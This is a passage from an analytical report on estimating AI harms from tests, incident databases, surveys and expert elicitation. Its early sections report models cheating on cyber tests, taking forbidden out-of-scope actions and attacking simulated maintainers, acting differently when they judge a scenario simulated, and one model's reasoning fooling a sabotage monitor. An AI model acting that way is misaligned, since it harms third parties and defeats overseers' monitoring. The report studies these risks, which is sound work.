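Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol provide real numbers to illustrate the problem. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports how often AISI caught the model trying to cheat on cyber tests. AISI defines cheating as taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, relays two OpenAI comparisons between Sol and Astra. In one, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and flagged behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to.

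| What the testers counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Going beyond the authorised target (OpenAI) | 48% | 0% |
| Attempts to cheat on cyber tests (AISI) | 12.6% | – |
| Unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulation (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Unsanctioned actions on the live internet (AISI) | 2.9% | – |
| Severe flags in simulated coding work (OpenAI) | 0.13% | 0.06% |

Sol's rates differ by a factor of more than 350. This is unsurprising because the tests count different things, but a reader who saw only one rate could easily mistake it for Sol's overall rate of misbehaviour. The ranking of the models also changes between tests, with Astra looking much safer than Sol in OpenAI's tests and much more dangerous in AISI's simulation. This seriously weakens the hope that relative rates will carry over from tests to the real world even if absolute rates do not.

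The last row is the closest of the five to ordinary use, because the tasks resemble real work and nobody chose them to provoke bad behaviour. It is based on 73 flags for Sol and 34 for Astra in 54,218 tasks. But the tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, whose work may not resemble that of its customers. A severe flag is also usually much less serious than a break-in.

A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, interprets the same results less favourably. Severe flags were about half as common for Astra as for Sol, while milder ones hardly changed. The post argues that this pattern fits training that suppresses particular symptoms without fixing the cause. It cites an earlier AISI test in which Astra attacked simulated outsiders up to 12% of the time when it was unclear whether internet use was allowed. The pattern of flags is weaker evidence than the post suggests, because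 a company that worked on the worst behaviour first would produce the same pattern. But if the post is right, a low rate on a familiar test would not carry over to the unfamiliar situations that an estimate has to cover.

Another weakness of simulations is that a model may act differently when it recognizes one. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly writing that their environment was simulated, so the results don't show how they would act if they believed the victims were real. For Mythos 5, there is some evidence from replays. Hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention the possibility but hardly changed what it did. Only an explicit statement that it was dealing with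 a live system stopped it from publishing the package by its original route.

These tests and incidents are strong evidence that current models can break into real systems without anyone asking them to. The severity of a handful of cases is known, though the agents involved were not trying to do damage. The frequency in ordinary use is almost unmeasured, but monitoring could put an upper limit on it. If a monitor checks *n* independent sessions and finds no case, the true rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/*n*. Showing that fewer than one session in 100,000 goes wrong would therefore take about 300,000 clean sessions, which is not many for a large AI company. The difficult part is building a monitor that misses no cases, as this calculation assumes.

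### Would the usual safeguards have stopped them?

Anthropic found that the cyber filters on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and that a second system, which checks the actions of coding agents, would have blocked two of them. OpenAI ran its own action checker on some of the runs from the Hugging Face attack and found that the checker would have flagged most of the dangerous steps.

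The result for the filters is limited evidence, because they are designed to block hacking and these agents had been told to hack something. A filter that prevents the incident by refusing the whole exercise may do nothing about an agent that strays while doing permitted work. The results for the action checkers are better evidence on that point, but both companies tested them on incidents they already knew about.

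One of Anthropic's monitors reads a model's written reasoning after the fact and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. As with the stages of the ransom attack, multiplying average rates is misleading when failures share a cause. Suppose a model acts recklessly in 1% of runs and a monitor misses 10% of reckless runs on average. The expected rate of undetected cases is 0.1%. If the reasoning that makes the model reckless also causes the monitor to miss 80% of reckless runs, the rate is 0.8%.

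Safeguards also hindered the defence. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. An estimate that compares a release with and without safeguards should include this drawback, although one example isn't enough to quantify it.

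### Grok and the images of real people

The agents in these incidents were being tested, and the public never had access to them in that form. Grok, xAI's chatbot, was already a public product in January 2026, when users of the social network X were getting it to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images without their consent. The episode showed that this kind of misuse can happen and that people want to do it. Two years earlier, Kapoor and colleagues had judged that open image models added considerably to this kind of abuse. Grok made a similar ability available on the same network where people posted the photographs.

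The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated how many such images Grok had made by classifying a sample and scaling up to the total output. The same method fails badly for AISI's 122 runs, but it is much more likely to work here. The sample comes from the population the estimate is about, so there is no need to extrapolate from tests to real-world use.

An invented example shows where the remaining uncertainty lies. Suppose that a tool makes a million images in a week, and that reviewers label 2,000 of a random 10,000 as sexualised. The estimate is 20% of a million, or 200,000. Sampling error is tiny, with a 95% interval from about 192,000 to 208,000. Now suppose that the reviewers correctly label every sexualised image but also wrongly label 5% of the harmless ones. The true share *p* then satisfies

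*p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*) = 0.20

which gives 15.8%, or 158,000 images. This is far outside the interval, so a large sample gives no protection against a loose definition or a careless label. The sample also has to be random. If it came from the posts that attracted the most attention, the share could be much too high.

A total like this doesn't show how many people were harmed. The 200,000 images might show 200,000 people once each or 2,000 people a hundred times each. Some might show invented people, or adults who had asked for the picture. An image that stays on one user's phone also does less damage than one that the victim's colleagues see. The Grok episode therefore gives an analyst a usable estimate of frequency but very little information about severity per case, which is nearly the opposite of what the break-ins provide.

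xAI responded by limiting image generation on X to paying subscribers, and then said that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters who tried Grok afterwards were still able to obtain sexualised images of people who, they told it, had not consented. A comparison of the output before and after such restrictions would be about the most direct measurement of a safeguard's effect that anyone could hope for, but it would need care. Publicity may bring in curious users just before a restriction and frighten others off after it. Some users may also move to another app, in which case the count on X falls by more than the harm does.

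## What do the data on AI harms leave out?

Researchers could sample Grok's images because so many appeared on a public social network. Most of the other data needed for a full estimate are privately held, and some don't exist.

| What the estimate needs | Who has the data | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Attackers, AI companies that monitor accounts, targets that notice | Occasional company reports on misuse |
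| Successes | Victims and investigators | Press reports, court cases, some legally required notices |
| People and assets reached | AI developers and their business customers | Selected usage figures, surveys |
| Severity | Victims, hospitals, insurers | Lawsuits and a few well-studied cases |
| What would have happened anyway | Nobody | Crime, health and accident statistics from before AI |

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic on 793 "threat actors" who broke the company's rules between March 2025 and February 2026. The median actor asked for help with about 15 different attack techniques. But the figures don't show how many others Anthropic failed to notice, or how many of the 793 went on to harm anyone.

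Public records of AI incidents leave out the harm that a system prevents, so they are little help in estimating what would have happened without it. A database may record a self-driving car hitting a cyclist, but it won't record the car braking when a tired driver would not have.

### Where the incident counts come from

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on people to send in links, mostly to news articles, which human editors sort into incidents. Mengesha and colleagues report that it had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Its entries were numbered up to 1618 by the end of July 2026.

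The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which is largely automatic. It takes groups of articles from a news service, and a language model classifies each event as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to harm) or neither. The OECD site listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards in September 2026. This is not a count of harms, because it includes hazards, which made up more than a third of the total when Mengesha and colleagues checked a few months earlier.

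The third well-known collection, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, takes its incidents from the AIID, so adding the two totals would count the same incidents twice. *How is AI harming us?* explains that the tracker uses a language model to sort some 1,600 of these incidents by cause, type of harm and severity. The sorting is useful because the AIID lists driverless cars alongside chatbots without a comprehensive structure. Simon Mylius, who developed the tracker, told TIME that this made it very hard to see trends. The accuracy of the sorting is less clear. The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. Even a perfect score on so few incidents would be compatible with an error rate of about one in four.

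The AIID has been growing faster. It added 101 incidents from August to October 2025, based on the range of entry numbers in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025), and 108 in the following three months, according to Atherton's next roundup (2026). The numbering implies 109 more from February to April 2026, and Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 has 148. The three-month count rose 47% in nine months, but this doesn't necessarily mean that harm increased. The counts are based on when editors added an incident, which can be long after it happened, and editors can add only what contributors find the time to send.

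### Six filters between a harm and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it, and tell somebody who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

Small differences at each filter add up to a large one. Suppose that a shocking reply from a famous chatbot has a 90% chance of passing each filter, and that a biased credit-scoring system in a poor country has a 40% chance. The chances of passing all six are

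0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

0.4⁶ ≈ 0.4%

If shocking replies and biased credit scoring were equally common, the database would contain about 130 cases of the first for every case of the second. An analyst who used it to decide which risk was bigger would mostly be measuring how newsworthy each harm is.

Language and country also affect which incidents are recorded. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) come almost exclusively from English-language media, and that contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents the media cover. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that the United States accounted for 46.9% of incidents in another collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC), while China accounted for 5.9%. Americans seem unlikely to suffer about eight times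 as many AI incidents as people in China, although they may well suffer more than most people because they use a lot of AI.

Slow harms are also easy to miss. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that both databases it used define an incident as a single event, which excludes damage that builds up over months or years. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children and warns that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that anyone would report. All of its cases come from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none contains a child's own account.

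Other faults make the counts too high. The AIM groups articles within a four-day window, so an article that appears a month later can create a second entry for the same event. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (*Whose Risks Count?*, 2026) merged the AIID, the AIAAIC and the AIM and removed duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents since 2016. When they were unsure whether two records described the same event, they kept both, because a wrong merger would erase an incident. Some duplicates probably remain.

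A single entry can also stand for many harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, which described two cases, and 12 for 2025, which they estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of the increase in cases came from two entries, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The number of entries rose sixfold and the estimated number of cases rose at least 5,000-fold, but neither figure is a sensible estimate of how much the harm grew.

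Finally, people can disagree about whether an entry belongs in the database. The AIID accepts alleged harms and near misses, and *Advancing Trustworthy AI* found that three incidents it cited as examples might not qualify under some definitions. People can also disagree about who was responsible. When hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems, the AIID listed both Meta and the hackers as deployers, but Allmendinger and colleagues assigned the roles themselves rather than accept the database's labels.

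Mengesha and colleagues think that so many harms go unreported that even a database with duplicates probably undercounts most kinds of harm. That seems right for broad categories, but it is less safe to assume for narrow ones, where a few unproven allegations could make up most of the entries.

### When incidents double and use triples

Suppose people use an AI system 10 million times in one year and 100 incidents follow. The next year, they use it 30 million times and 200 incidents follow. The rate has fallen by a third, from 10 incidents per million uses to 6.7, but journalists would report that incidents had doubled.

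US regulators require companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving systems. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 such reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Using an industry association's totals and Waymo's announcements, they estimated that self-driving cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. So although the number of reports nearly doubled, the estimated rate fell from 9.4 crashes per million miles to about 5.5.

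The mileage for 2025 is a rough extrapolation. But if the 2024 figures are right, harm per mile fell in 2025 unless the cars drove less than about 108 million miles that year, which is 42% below the estimate. Mengesha and colleagues estimate a 91% probability that use rose while harm per mile fell.

Most kinds of AI have neither compulsory crash reports nor published mileage. Their incident counts mix three things together:

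recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

In the invented example, uses tripled and recorded incidents doubled, so harms per use multiplied by the share of harms recorded fell by a third. Harms per use fell by a third if the recorded share stayed the same, but rose by a third if that share halved, perhaps because journalists had lost interest. Incident counts and usage data are therefore not enough to tell whether the system became safer.

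Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a stable bias cancels out when an analyst compares two years, but press attention isn't stable. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which combines official records of aviation accidents, cites research showing that news coverage per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 even as fatal accidents became less frequent. According to the OECD's website, AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This measure adjusts for the growth in AI coverage, but it still depends on what journalists write about, and it would fall if they published more articles about AI companies' stock prices.

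Even a reliable rate of harm would apply to AI systems with today's safeguards, so an analyst would still have to estimate how much higher the rate would be without them.

### Estimating what nobody reported

Ecologists use a method called capture and recapture to estimate the number of animals they cannot see. For example, they catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 50 fish and find that 10 have marks. Since a fifth of the second catch is marked, the 100 marked fish are probably about a fifth of the population, so the lake holds about 500.

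The same calculation can work with two lists of incidents. If the first list has *n*₁ incidents, the second has *n*₂, and *m* incidents are on both, the estimated total is

*N* = (*n*₁ × *n*₂) / *m*

The Lincoln–Petersen estimator uses the overlap between two databases to estimate the total number of incidents. If one database has 300 incidents, another has 200, and 60 appear in both, the estimated total is 300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000. The two databases together contain 440 different incidents, so about 560 are missing from both.

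*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses a more elaborate version of this method and estimates that existing records include between 62% and 81% of the deaths on that route. With a similar figure for AI incidents, analysts would know how far to scale up the number of known cases.

Unfortunately, the formula assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. Suppose that 1,000 incidents really happened but journalists covered only 400 of them, and that both databases rely on the press. The first picks up 75% of the covered incidents, which is 300, and the second picks up 50%, which is 200. The expected overlap is now 150, and the estimate becomes

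300 × 200 / 150 = 400

The method has correctly estimated the number of incidents that journalists covered, but it leaves out the other 600. An analyst might wrongly conclude that the two databases had found most of the incidents.

This is roughly the situation with the AIID and the AIM, which Mengesha and colleagues think draw on substantially overlapping sources. The problem is worse with the AIID and MIT's tracker, because every incident in the tracker comes from the AIID. The formula therefore gives the size of the AIID as the estimated total, which would mean that no incidents are missing.

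Failing to match records of the same incident has the opposite effect and raises the estimate. If the analyst in the example recognised only 75 of the 150 shared incidents, the estimate would double to 800. The rule of keeping doubtful records apart helps avoid losing incidents, but it would inflate an estimate of unreported ones. Nobody could tell whether the two errors cancelled out.

More lists and better statistics help only partly. The Mediterranean study adjusts for shared causes such as weather and incident severity, but reports that some dependence between its sources may remain. No statistical model can count incidents that had no chance of appearing on any list. To count those, researchers need sources that don't depend on press reports, such as hospital records, insurance claims or companies' internal logs.

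### What cybercriminals and their victims keep quiet

Cyberattacks are far better documented than most AI harms, but Murray and colleagues still found large gaps when they gathered data for SaferAI's baselines. They relied on security companies, consultancies, government agencies, the police and the specialist press, and sometimes found widely different values for the same statistic.

Attackers reveal little about themselves, and what they do reveal is usually about attacks that succeeded. There is therefore little information about how many groups exist, how often they try, or how often they fail. Suppose records show 100 successful attacks in a year. These could come from 1,000 attempts with a 10% chance of success or 10,000 attempts with a 1% chance. The baseline harm is the same in both cases, but an AI model that made every attempt succeed would multiply it by ten in the first case and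 by a hundred in the second.

Mengesha and colleagues found that Verizon's yearly reports on data breaches seem to leave out many failed attacks. In the 2026 report, about 96% of the recorded security incidents at large financial firms were confirmed breaches. This is more likely because the firms deal with failed attacks internally, and call in outside investigators only when data has escaped, than because almost every attack succeeds.

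The same reports show how unreliable a trend can be. Breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Verizon did not know the size of the firm in 892 of those 1,300 cases, and the organisations that supply its data change from year to year. Mengesha and colleagues also found no source that recorded whether the attackers had used AI, and they concluded that the trend in AI-enabled breaches at these firms was "unclassifiable".

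Victims can report only the attacks they detect, and Murray and colleagues note that some victims hide attacks they do detect to protect their reputations. Insurers learn of some losses that the public doesn't, but mainly those of their own customers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, estimates that 1% to 10% of all cyber losses are insured. If insurers paid out $1 billion in a year, total losses could be anywhere from $10 billion to $100 billion. The major insurers also didn't set up a partnership to share their data until 2021.

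Murray and colleagues suggest that later studies could use confidential data, as one team did with records from Google's threat intelligence group. But even confidential data would go out of date quickly. One ransomware group used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files but now increasingly only steals them, so last year's figures for the cost of restoring systems may no longer apply.

### Who depends on which system?

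Estimating exposure requires knowing who uses an AI system and who relies on those users. No public register appears to show which hospitals, power companies or age groups depend on which models. Mengesha and colleagues found that, for most kinds of AI harm, data on use either do not exist or are not public.

Developers have much of this information and choose what to publish. OpenAI has published the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of crisis, but by May 2026 Google had not done so for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues therefore had to apply OpenAI's percentages to every chatbot. Doing so became riskier as ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to 60%. Chatbots that play a character have far fewer users but are popular with teenagers, so an average based on ChatGPT may be least accurate for some of the most vulnerable people.

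Surveys fill some of the gap. In an October 2025 survey, 35% of American adults under 50 said they used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. This suggests a very large number of people are exposed, but an analyst would also need to know which systems they use, how serious their problems are, and whether they have anyone else to talk to.

Information about how organisations use AI is scattered along the supply chain. A hospital may buy software for summarising patients' notes without knowing which model it runs on. The software company knows the model and the hospital, but not how well the staff would cope if the software failed. The model's developer may know only that a software company is sending it a lot of requests. None of the three could work out alone how many patients would suffer if the model stopped working or began making subtle mistakes.

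Even after an accident, it can be hard to trace who made the system involved and who else uses it. Allmendinger and colleagues coded an incident in which a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital. The press coverage didn't identify the robot's maker, so nobody could use that coverage to find other warehouses with the same machine.

Criminals could use a full public register as a list of targets. A regulator could instead keep the details confidential and publish totals, such as the number of hospitals that depend on each of the five largest suppliers. Those totals would be enough to detect the kind of shared dependence that makes one failure so damaging.

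### What the reporting laws will supply

The European Union's AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report them to the EU's AI Office. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the reports lead to individual investigations, but nobody is required to combine or publish them, and the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

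The first kind of report may also be slow to arrive. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that a law in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require only a handful of frontier developers to report AI incidents. The laws cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement to make the reports public, and as of May 2026 they knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents.

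These laws should give authorities better information about the worst events at the biggest developers. They will help much less with the rest of the estimate, because a fraudster's thousand failed attempts or a hospital's lack of backups would not normally count as a serious incident. The EU requires some providers to monitor their systems after release, which could produce data on use, but its rules don't specify how to analyse the data.

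Companies listed on US stock exchanges must also tell investors about important risks. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved. In half of the cases, the company mentioned that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. The filings covered the type of risk in 67% of system failures, but in only 2% of cases where the harm fell on society more broadly, such as disinformation. This makes sense because the filings exist to protect investors. They also leave out companies not registered with the US securities regulator, such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

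Even an old and well-organised system of investigation, like aviation's, can leave gaps in the public record. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites a finding that only 57% of 269 commercial accidents between 2018 and 2023 had a published final report.

Confidential reports could still improve public estimates. An authority could compare the incidents that companies report with those in the AIID and publish only the two totals and the overlap. Because many company reports would come from internal monitoring rather than the news, these two lists would suit capture-recapture estimation better than two press-based databases do. They would not be fully independent, since a news story may prompt a company to file a report. The authority could reduce that problem by recording whether the company found each incident before the press did.

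## How far can the estimates be trusted?

When records are missing, analysts mostly ask experts. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2022) describes expert elicitation as a method researchers use when data are absent or uninformative and someone still has to make a critical decision. That describes estimates of harm without safeguards well, so many of the figures in the biological and cyber estimates are expert judgements.

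### Investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate

SaferAI's experts followed the IDEA protocol, which takes its name from its four steps. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*, explain it for conservation work, where officials often need figures on threatened species that nobody has measured. As Murray and colleagues used it, the protocol works like this:

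1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the whole risk model and the background evidence, then gives a first set of estimates alone, with written reasons.
2. **Discuss.** The organisers collect the answers and look for the largest disagreements. The experts then discuss these as a group.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert gives a second set of estimates. They don't have to agree, or to change their minds.
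4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second set.

The first round is private, so everyone forms a view before hearing the most confident person in the group. The discussion can then show when two experts differ only because they read the question differently.

For each number, the experts give their range before their best guess, because people who start with a best guess tend to set their range too close to it. Their confidence in the range, from 50% to 100%, can also matter a lot. Suppose two experts both say a stage of an attack succeeds between 10% and 30% of the time, but one is 90% sure of the range and the other only 60% sure. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve, the second expert's 90% range runs from about 0% to 40%, twice as wide as the first expert's.

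SaferAI's simulation draws equally from every expert's estimates, which preserves their disagreements but gives outliers a lot of influence. If eight experts think that 200 criminal groups would carry out an attack and a ninth thinks 2,000 would, the median is 200 and the mean is 400. Something similar happened in the one scenario that human experts assessed, ransomware against small companies. Murray and colleagues report a mean loss with AI that was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results.

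### What SaferAI's checks found

In one test, a reviewer objected to all three falsified probabilities, though two of his objections were mild. Murray and colleagues had made the test easier by warning him that the scenario might contain deliberately false values.

| Stage of the attack | Original value | Falsified value | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
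| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files to steal | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle for attackers |

He clearly rejected only the last value, which was wildly wrong. If he had let the two milder errors pass, the estimated chance of a successful attack would have been about 2.2 times too high:

(0.85 / 0.50) × (0.90 / 0.70) ≈ 2.2

The published log also leaves out his comments on the nine genuine values. A reviewer who objected to six of the twelve values at random would catch all three false ones about 9% of the time. The test shows that a specialist can spot a gross error, but it doesn't show that review makes the remaining numbers accurate.

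Another check measured how well experts judged their own uncertainty. SaferAI had approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Murray and colleagues reasoned that an expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should give a wide range, because the disagreement suggests the expert may be wrong. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the range and how far the best guess was from the group's average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the expert's widest ranges always went with the most unusual guesses, and one near 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. The nine correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

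So some experts seem to have adjusted their ranges sensibly while others hardly did. But the score compares experts only with one another. All nine could score well if they were wrong in the same way, and an expert who was confident and right would score badly if the others were wrong. Some answers also showed clear signs of inattention or fatigue. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert hadn't noticed the baseline, and another gave the same answer however capable the AI was. Each expert had to provide about 50 sets of estimates for this one scenario.

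That workload is why SaferAI used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. It wrote five profiles of cybersecurity specialists and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as each of them. For the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. The model multiplies three such quantities, so the gap can grow quickly. If all three were 70% lower, their product would be 97% lower:

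0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

In the full model, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates. If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, SaferAI's results for them are much lower than human experts' estimates would be. Nobody knows whether it does or which group is closer to the truth, and the human experts may have overestimated the increase.

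The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this is little reason to trust their estimates, since one language model wrote all their answers. At times they estimated less risk from a more capable AI than from a weaker one. This makes little sense, because they had been told that the stronger AI could do everything the weaker one could. The human experts' totals rose steadily with capability, but the humans had seen all the tasks together, which may have prompted them to give rising answers.

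### Forecasts that events could check

None of these checks compares an expert's answer with what happened. Two forecasts about AI and biology can be compared with what happened, and the forecasters were wrong in opposite directions.

The earlier forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of 68 people. Most of them expected AI to match the best team of virologists on the written test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

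This was an error about timing, but it affects the risk figures too. A consistent forecaster's baseline should be an average of the risk with and without a pass. If *c* is the probability that AI passes in time and *r* is the yearly risk of an epidemic if it doesn't, the median expert's figures (0.3% at baseline and 1.5% with a pass) give

0.3% = *c* × 1.5% + (1 − *c*) × *r*

With *c* at 10%, *r* is about 0.17%. Once AI has passed the test, *c* is 100%, and the forecaster should raise the risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. (The published figures are medians from many people, which need not obey this formula exactly.)

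That increase does not seem to have happened. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a later survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The institute began planning it in August 2025, months after o3's result. Its 77 participants again gave a median of 0.3%, for a slightly broader definition that also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The two panels differed in composition, and some participants may not have known about o3. But the simplest explanation is that passing the test seemed more alarming when it was a distant possibility than after it had happened. The 1.5% figure therefore deserves some suspicion.

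The later survey also asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the result of the novice laboratory trial before they were told the outcome. The table gives each group's median forecast of the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks. The last column shows roughly how much each group expected AI to help.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
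|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.8** |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Parry and colleagues conclude that people with good forecasting records did better than people who knew the subject, though they warn that the groups were small. None of the differences they tested between groups was statistically significant.

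The ranking also depends on whether forecasts are judged on the overall success rate or on the effect of AI, which matters more for marginal risk. The virologists badly overestimated how many novices would succeed, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But they predicted the smallest proportional benefit from AI, and that prediction was the closest to the result.

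In a model such as Righetti's, if experts overestimate laboratory success by a factor of two both with and without AI, the baseline and the added risk are both twice what they should be, but AI still multiplies the risk by the same amount. If they overestimate only the help that AI gives, the baseline is unaffected but the added risk is too high. The forecasters seem to have made both mistakes about the AI of mid-2025.

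After learning the results, 65 of the 77 answered again. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of the risk of an outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That is a small change for people who had expected five times as many successes with AI as there were, but it is reasonable because the trial measured one part of the route to an epidemic, using models that would be years out of date by 2028.

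Even the 15 people who had predicted the trial best lowered their median only from 0.18% to 0.10%. Their original figure was not far from everyone else's, so skill at predicting the trial made little difference to the risk estimate. Individuals disagreed much more. In the first round, a quarter of all forecasters gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

The forecasters now expect 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeats the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. They may be underestimating how fast AI improves, as the earlier panel did with the virology test. The two misses suggest that people have underestimated how soon AI would give good answers and overestimated how much those answers would make a beginner competent. An analyst can't assume that these errors cancel out.

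The two surveys share a sponsor and are also linked through Righetti, who co-wrote the study behind the first, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). Righetti also co-wrote the laboratory trial and the bioterrorism model. This overlap is not improper, but it means that the evidence on this question comes from a small group of people.

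### When the harm never happens

These forecasts could be scored because o3 took the test and the novices went into the laboratory. Nobody can score the main estimate this way if the company releases its model with safeguards.

Suppose a company thinks that two descriptions of its new model are equally likely. In one, the unprotected model would cause 1,000 serious frauds a year, and safeguards would stop 99% of them. In the other, it would cause ten, and safeguards would stop none. The company releases the model with safeguards and counts ten frauds. Both descriptions imply that number, so the company still has no reason to favour either. People will credit the safeguards or call them a waste of money depending on whether they already thought the model dangerous or harmless.

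Better records would help settle the argument. If the first description is right, the company's filters should have stopped about 990 attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. The company can count blocked requests and ask investigators to judge a sample. It can't know how many of those users would have committed the fraud, but if the filters had blocked only 20 requests all year, the first description would be hard to believe.

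#### 510,000 deaths

The best-known recent estimate of this kind concerned Covid-19. On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that an "unmitigated" epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain. They assumed that each infected person would initially infect 2.4 others, that 81% of the population would eventually catch the virus, and that about 0.9% of those infected would die. They also assumed no control measures and no spontaneous changes in behaviour, a combination they called unlikely.

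The government imposed a lockdown a week later, so the unmitigated scenario behind the estimate of 510,000 deaths never happened. The actual toll therefore doesn't prove that the model failed, as some critics claimed, nor does it confirm the estimate. By the middle of 2022, more than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom had died with Covid-19 on their death certificates, but this was after lockdowns, vaccines and new variants, none of which were in the scenario. Researchers could check parts of the estimate more easily than the total, such as how readily the virus spread in the first weeks and what share of infected people died.

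The assumption about behaviour is the most relevant part for AI. With hospitals full and neighbours dying, many people would have stayed at home without an order. Suppose, for illustration, that their caution alone would have reduced deaths from 510,000 to 300,000, and that government measures reduced them further to 200,000. The measures then saved 100,000 lives, but someone who subtracted 200,000 from 510,000 would credit them with saving 310,000.

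An analyst estimating AI harm can make the same mistake by assuming that banks, software companies and the public would do nothing as losses mounted. Comparing outcomes with and without the company's safeguards will then exaggerate what those safeguards achieve. The estimate of 510,000 deaths was for a narrower case than many readers thought, one in which people took no precautions of their own. It was still useful in March 2020 because it showed what people had to avoid, and because voluntary caution might have come too late.

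#### Fifty-five years of reactor accidents

Nuclear engineers have had longer to revise their estimates. In 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission published WASH-740, a study of the worst conceivable accident at a large power reactor. In the most severe case, half of the reactor's radioactive fission products escaped into the air. The study estimated that this would cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage, but did not calculate how likely it was.

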